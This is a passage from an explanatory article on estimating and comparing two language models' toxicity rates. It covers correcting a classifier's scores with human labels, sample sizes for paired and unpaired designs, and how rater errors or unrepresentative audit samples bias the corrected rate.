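When both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can use pairs of outputs to correct the difference directly. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the number of human labels saved then depends on how closely the scorer's difference on each prompt correlates with the human score difference. Paired designs generally needed fewer labels on their six machine-translation datasets. But a classifier that works reasonably well on each model separately may save few labels in a paired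 design if most of the differences it finds between paired outputs are false alarms.

### What sample would settle a one-point difference?

By the usual convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For a one-point difference, that requires a standard error of at most about 0.36 points.

Suppose the tuned model produced 24 more toxic outputs than the reference model out of 2,400, a difference of one percentage point, and the classifier missed all 24. If the reference model's miss rate is still 1 in 300, detecting the difference would require labelling about 770 unflagged outputs per model instead of 300. Adding the 273 flagged outputs brings the total for both models to about 1,800 labels. Labelling random outputs without using the classifier would take about 2,900, so labelling every flagged output saves more than a third of the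 work in this case. An evaluator could probably save more by sampling heavily among outputs that score just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be common, and weighting the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

Those numbers are enough to compare these 4,800 outputs. Estimating how the models differ on other prompts of the same kind takes more prompts, because the ones used are only a sample. With true rates of 1.9% and 2.9%, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.44 points even if people labelled every output without error. The evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts if the two models' outputs are treated as independent. Fewer are needed if both models answer the same prompts and tend to produce toxic answers to the same ones.

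### What the correction cannot fix

Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so the corrected rate reflects the raters' definition of toxicity and their mistakes. If the raters mistake slang for abuse in 24 of the tuned model's 137 false alarms, its corrected rate rises from 1.9% to 2.9%. A mistake among the unflagged outputs changes the rate more, because each label there counts more than seven times. It is worth having several people check every toxic label in that group.

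The correction also fails if the labelled outputs differ from those the scorer graded. Suppose half of the tuned model's unflagged outputs answer mild prompts and half answer severe ones, and the raters see only the mild half. They find one toxic output in 300, but the true share in the severe half is 2%. The classifier has missed about 26 toxic outputs, not 7, and the true rate is 2.7%. The calculated interval would not include this error, because it covers only random sampling error. Labels collected before a change of threshold, prompt or classifier version can mislead in the same way. The evaluator should therefore draw the audit sample from the final outputs and compare the labels with the final scores.
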